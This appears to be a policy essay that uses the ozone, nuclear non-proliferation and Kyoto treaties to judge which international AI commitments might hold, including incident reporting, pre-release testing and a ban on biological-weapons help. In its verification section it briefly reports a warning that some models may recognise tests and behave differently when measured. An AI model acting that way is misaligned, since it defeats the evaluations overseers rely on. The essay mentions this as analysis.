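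India's delegate said in London that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. India had wanted a much larger fund, and a critical opinion article in The Hindu says it asked for $1 billion. UNEP reports that the Multilateral Fund had approved about $345 million for India by the end of 2025, and the fund's published budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion. Because the parties set each donor's share by formula, the fund avoided the shortage of money that affected UNESCO's communication aid programme, which relied on voluntary contributions.

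Pfluger thinks the two countries joined mainly because of the payments, and that trade sanctions helped. The effects of payments and sanctions are hard to separate, since China wanted both help for its factories and continued access to export markets. The parties have now phased out more than 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals, and WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by the middle of this century.

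The United States had reasons other than the fund to want the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that American officials found that the benefits to their own country far outweighed the costs. Ozone loss meant more skin cancer at home, and by these estimates the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. American companies were also ahead in developing substitutes. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988.

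### A right to nuclear technology in return for a ban on weapons

The NPT places most of its burden on members without nuclear weapons. They promise never to acquire any, while the five states that had exploded one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs.

Some states said the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hold back their development. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers thought that nuclear explosions might dig canals and harbours, and Brazil wanted to keep the right to use explosions this way. The negotiators refused because nobody can tell a device for digging a harbour from a bomb. India objected to giving up the option of building nuclear weapons while the existing arsenals stayed in place.

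In reply, the negotiators included in Article IV an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Countries with the technology also agreed to cooperate in spreading its benefits. In Article VI, all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Washington and Moscow had by then settled their own differences, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts. The General Assembly commended the final treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among the 21 abstainers. The treaty took effect in March 1970.

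The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance mainly by tracking quantities of nuclear material. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they seal containers and install cameras so that nobody can move material unseen between visits. Their threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, which is roughly enough for a state to make a bomb.

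Many developing countries were disappointed by the technology the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. In May 1974 India, still outside the treaty, set off what it called a peaceful explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports, which governments in the Global South have criticised ever since as a breach of Article IV. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, so India got the trade without joining the treaty.

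The ban on nuclear weapons has nevertheless held better than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. States joined without a large fund to persuade them. Most had no weapons programme to give up, and each benefited if its neighbours also stayed without one. Allies such as West Germany and Japan also had an American guarantee of protection.

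The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not always held. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, and they learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The treaty's promise to negotiate on disarmament, which sets no deadline and no number of warheads, has held least well.

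### Kyoto and the Senate's 95 votes

On climate change, it was the United States, the richest country, that argued a treaty would hurt its economy. Governments had decided in Berlin in 1995 that the next climate agreement would set new limits only for industrial countries. On 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any such agreement, according to the Congressional Record.

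The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions. An agreement could limit American emissions only if it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, and it could not seriously harm the American economy through effects such as job losses, trade disadvantages or higher energy costs. The senators noted that the exemption covered 129 countries, including China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, and that emissions from developing countries were on course to pass those of rich countries as early as 2015. They were right about the trend, since China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide within about a decade.

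The exempt countries argued that they had done little to cause the problem and needed energy to grow. Each side could therefore call limits on itself a barrier to development, and the United States and the Global South could argue similarly about AI.

In Kyoto that December, industrial countries accepted emissions cuts averaging about 5 per cent for 2008–12. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President Bush rejected it, citing the 95–0 vote. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

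Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, make participants comply and require substantial cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. China and India could join because the treaty asked them for no cuts. Russia could join because its industry had collapsed and its limit left it with surplus allowances to sell. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25 per cent above it. Canada left the treaty in December 2012.

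Barrett was a little too pessimistic about compliance. The industrial countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets for 2008–12, although a recession helped and several of them bought emission credits from abroad. But these countries produced a falling share of the world's emissions, so meeting the targets did little for the climate.

The unequal treatment of countries cannot fully explain the Senate's refusal. The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol without a dissenting vote, even though it gave developing countries ten extra years and so would have failed the Senate's condition that they act in the same period. Sunstein has a better explanation, which is that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it would gain, according to the estimates that American officials trusted under presidents of both parties. The Paris Agreement of 2015 had softer terms, with each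 country setting its own target and none legally bound to reach it, but the United States has left that agreement twice.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Chemical makers and users, first in rich countries | States without nuclear weapons | Rich countries, across most of their economies |
| What they got in return | A fund and technology for developing countries | A right to peaceful technology, and neighbours without bombs | A slower change in the climate, decades later |
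| Could others check? | Yes, from yearly reports and air samples | Yes at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | Mostly, from fuel statistics |
| Did the leading producers agree? | Yes | Yes, the United States and the Soviet Union | No |

The clearest difference between Kyoto and the two treaties that held is that the leading producers agreed to those two. Payment mattered a great deal to China and India in 1990, but the NPT spread without much of it. Kyoto did not hold even though the emissions it covered were reasonably easy to count.

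Three cases cannot prove a general rule, and the leaders agreed partly because of the cost. Replacing a few chemicals was much cheaper than changing how a country makes its electricity. This suggests that a limit on the total growth of AI would resemble Kyoto, because the cost would spread through the economy and companies would have no substitute to sell. A rule that removed one dangerous capability from a few systems would be closer to Montreal.

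### Krasner on why poor countries seek rules through majorities

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, published *Structural Conflict* in 1985, just after the United States left UNESCO. He examined why developing countries kept demanding new international rules instead of concentrating on better terms under the existing ones. He thought they wanted control as well as more money, whereas the usual explanation was money alone.

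In Krasner's account, most developing countries were weak both abroad and at home. A fall in the price of copper or coffee could ruin the government of a country that exported little else and had too small a tax base to make up the loss. Such governments preferred rules that let states, rather than markets, decide who gets what, because they had at least some power as states and little in markets. The New Delhi ministers' complaint that a few agencies decided what the world should know fits this account well.

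The United States had helped build the UN bodies when it was at its strongest, and new majorities could now use them to vote against its preferences. A majority could change the text of a rule, but this did not change who owned the satellites, ships or news agencies. The more often a majority tried to change the rules, the less reason Washington had to support the organisation.

Krasner found that developing countries did better where existing rules gave every state authority. Each country controls its own airspace, so even a poor one could bargain over landing rights and start an airline. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention shows the same difference within one treaty. Coastal states gained economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore, which they could exercise themselves. The majority also wanted companies that mined the deep seabed to hand over technology, but this required the consent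 of those companies' home countries. In 1994 governments rewrote those terms to suit the industrial countries, and the United States still has not joined the convention.

The theory explains why developing countries held out for a share of control over the ozone fund, which payment alone does not explain. They got equal voting power, which *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". If donors alone directed a fund for AI capacity, it would probably satisfy developing countries less than its size suggested.

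Krasner's argument is less useful for predicting what these countries would accept on AI safety. A government that wants control over its own affairs may resent a foreign inspector but also welcome a rule that gives it some power over a foreign developer.

### Drezner's four outcomes

Daniel Drezner, also an American political scientist, begins *All Politics Is Global* (2007) with the strongest states. He defines a great power in regulation by the size of its market, because a government can offer or refuse other countries access to it. Governments prefer international standards close to their own, since changing domestic rules is expensive and annoys companies that have adapted to them. The result depends on whether the great powers agree with each other and whether other states go along.

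| | Great powers agree with each other | Great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Other states mostly go along | Harmonised standards: one set of rules, widely followed | Rival standards: each power recruits followers for its own rules |
| Other states object | Club standards: the powers agree in a small group and press the rest to follow | Sham standards: a text that nobody enforces |

The information order fits Drezner's category of club standards. The Soviet Union was a military superpower but had little to offer in trade, so by his definition the great powers were the United States and Western Europe. Both agreed that governments should not be held responsible for the press, and most developing countries objected. In such cases, Drezner's scheme predicts that the great powers will leave the universal forum and settle the rules elsewhere, as they did in the trade talks of 1986–94.

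Drezner's category of sham standards describes the texts the majority got, the Mass Media Declaration and the Belgrade resolution, rather well. It doesn't fit the dispute as a whole, because his scheme is about where effective rules come from, and the rules that companies and governments later had to obey came from the trade talks. Film and television are an exception, because Europe and the United States disagreed about them and each kept its own rules.

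The great powers in AI are the United States, the European Union and China, whose market has grown enormously since Drezner wrote. The European Union regulates developers by law, Washington opposes international rules and exports its own technology, and China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Most other governments want access to the technology and will take it from more than one supplier, as Kazakhstan and Brazil have, so they are not resisting these offers. AI governance in 2026 is therefore a case of rival standards.

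There are two reasons to doubt this classification. The first is that the General Assembly's resolutions on AI look like sham standards, since states accepted them without having to change anything. But sham standards arise when most other states object to what the great powers want, and on AI, poorer countries mainly object to being left out. The second, more serious reason is the talk of "joint guardrails" between Trump and Xi. If the two powers agreed on safety rules that other countries disliked, AI would move to club standards, and the two would use access to chips and models as pressure. So far there is too little evidence of such a move.

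Under this scheme, the type of standard also depends on the AI issue. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to restrict powerful open-weight models would be a club standard, because many poorer governments would object. Hardly any government would openly object to keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons, so a harmonised standard is possible on that issue.

### Three possible AI commitments

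The four questions give the following answers for three commitments that governments or developers have proposed, including at the Security Council in September.

| Commitment | Who would bear the cost | What others would get | Could others check? | Do the leading producers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Developers and their governments, lightly | Earlier warnings | Partly, when a victim notices | Partly: a US–China channel exists |
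| Testing before release | A few developers | Evidence about the systems they import | Yes for public releases, no for models kept in-house | No common rule |
| A ban on AI help with biological weapons | Developers, especially of open-weight models | Protection from a pathogen that could cross borders | Only with tests | Yes, in principle |

Incident reporting would be the easiest to adopt. It costs little, and a poor country could hardly call a warning a barrier to development. The ozone treaty similarly requires each party to report its production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. But those figures mattered because the parties had also agreed on limits to compare them with. Governments would learn from an incident report that something had gone wrong, but the report would not oblige anyone to prevent incidents. A government could also often hide an incident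 if nobody outside the company had noticed it.

A ban on AI help with biological weapons has the broadest support but the worst precedent. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, then built a huge secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it thought inspectors would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. US officials could raise the same objections to inspecting AI laboratories. Agreement between the leading powers was not enough for the convention to hold, and a promise that AI will not help anyone make a pathogen would have the same weakness if it came without inspections.

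Testing AI models before release resembles the Montreal Protocol in several ways. The cost falls on a few producers in rich countries and China, while importing countries benefit and could enforce testing through trade. A government could refuse to license a commercial model without a test report, much as parties to the Protocol refused CFCs from countries outside it. The European Union's market is large enough for such a refusal to matter to any developer. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because people can download them without any import check.

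A general testing duty still fails for the reason Kyoto did. American developers voluntarily give their government early access to models, but Washington opposes having the UN set requirements. A test limited to biological weapons would have a better chance. Independent specialists would try to get a new model to help with the dangerous steps in making a pathogen, and the developer would have to fix any problems they found before release. The leading powers already accept the purpose of such a rule, and it would provide a check that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Of the possible commitments, this one most resembles the agreements that held.

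The burden would also be small. A filter that blocks a narrow range of questions leaves nearly all of a model's uses intact, so it works rather like a substitute for CFCs. The model would refuse some virologists' legitimate questions, and developers would need a way to give them access. The burden is greater for open-weight models because users can remove a filter, so the developer might have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data or withhold the model.

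Agreement is harder to reach on AI than it was on ozone. Sunstein showed that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs alone. It would gain less from testing only American AI models, since an attacker could use a Chinese one instead. Each power therefore has a reason to want the other bound, but also a reason to wait.

The other difference is bargaining power. The ozone fund paid countries that could have ruined the treaty by staying outside it. Most developing countries could not ruin an agreement on advanced AI, because they do not build it, so rich countries have less reason to pay them. The United States and China could ruin it. They would have to conclude that the rule serves their domestic interests, as American officials did about ozone in the 1980s.

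### Whether anyone could verify it

A sceptic could accept the comparison and still say that AI is harder to verify than CFCs, plutonium or carbon dioxide, which are all physical substances. Plutonium gives off radiation, and factories and power stations are hard to hide. Scientists can detect illicit CFC emissions without a government's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China stepped up its inspections, and emissions fell.

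Chemical emissions collect in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them, but AI has no equivalent. Someone can copy a model onto a small drive, and a data centre training a dangerous system looks from outside much like one running a search engine. An inspector who has a model's weights still cannot tell from them what it can do. Testing the model may not settle the question either, because the UN's scientific panel has warned that some models may recognise a test, and such a model, unlike a chemical, could behave differently when measured.

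AI inspectors would have very few places to visit, because a handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, build the strongest models, whereas the IAEA has to follow nuclear material through hundreds of facilities. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could also record where large quantities go. Developers of the strongest models also release them under their own names and sell them, which makes a rule about release much easier to check than a rule about secret research.

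This reply works for a test before release, but not well for anything wider. In Iraq, inspectors who saw only declared sites missed a secret nuclear weapons programme that was uncovered in 1991. Similarly, a company or an army could use a powerful model for months without releasing it. Finding such a model would require access to data centres, which no major power has offered to its rivals.

The small number of developers is also temporary. As chips and training methods improve, more companies will be able to build models that only a few can build now, and an inspectorate designed for six developers could have to inspect sixty. The ozone treaty's parties had a similar problem when scientists found that the first cuts were too small and that other chemicals also damaged the ozone layer. For chemicals already covered, the parties can tighten the limits by a decision that binds every member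 without a new round of ratification. In London they used this power to turn a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. An AI agreement would need a similar way to adjust its threshold, because a fixed definition of the most capable models would soon cover too many systems or the wrong ones.
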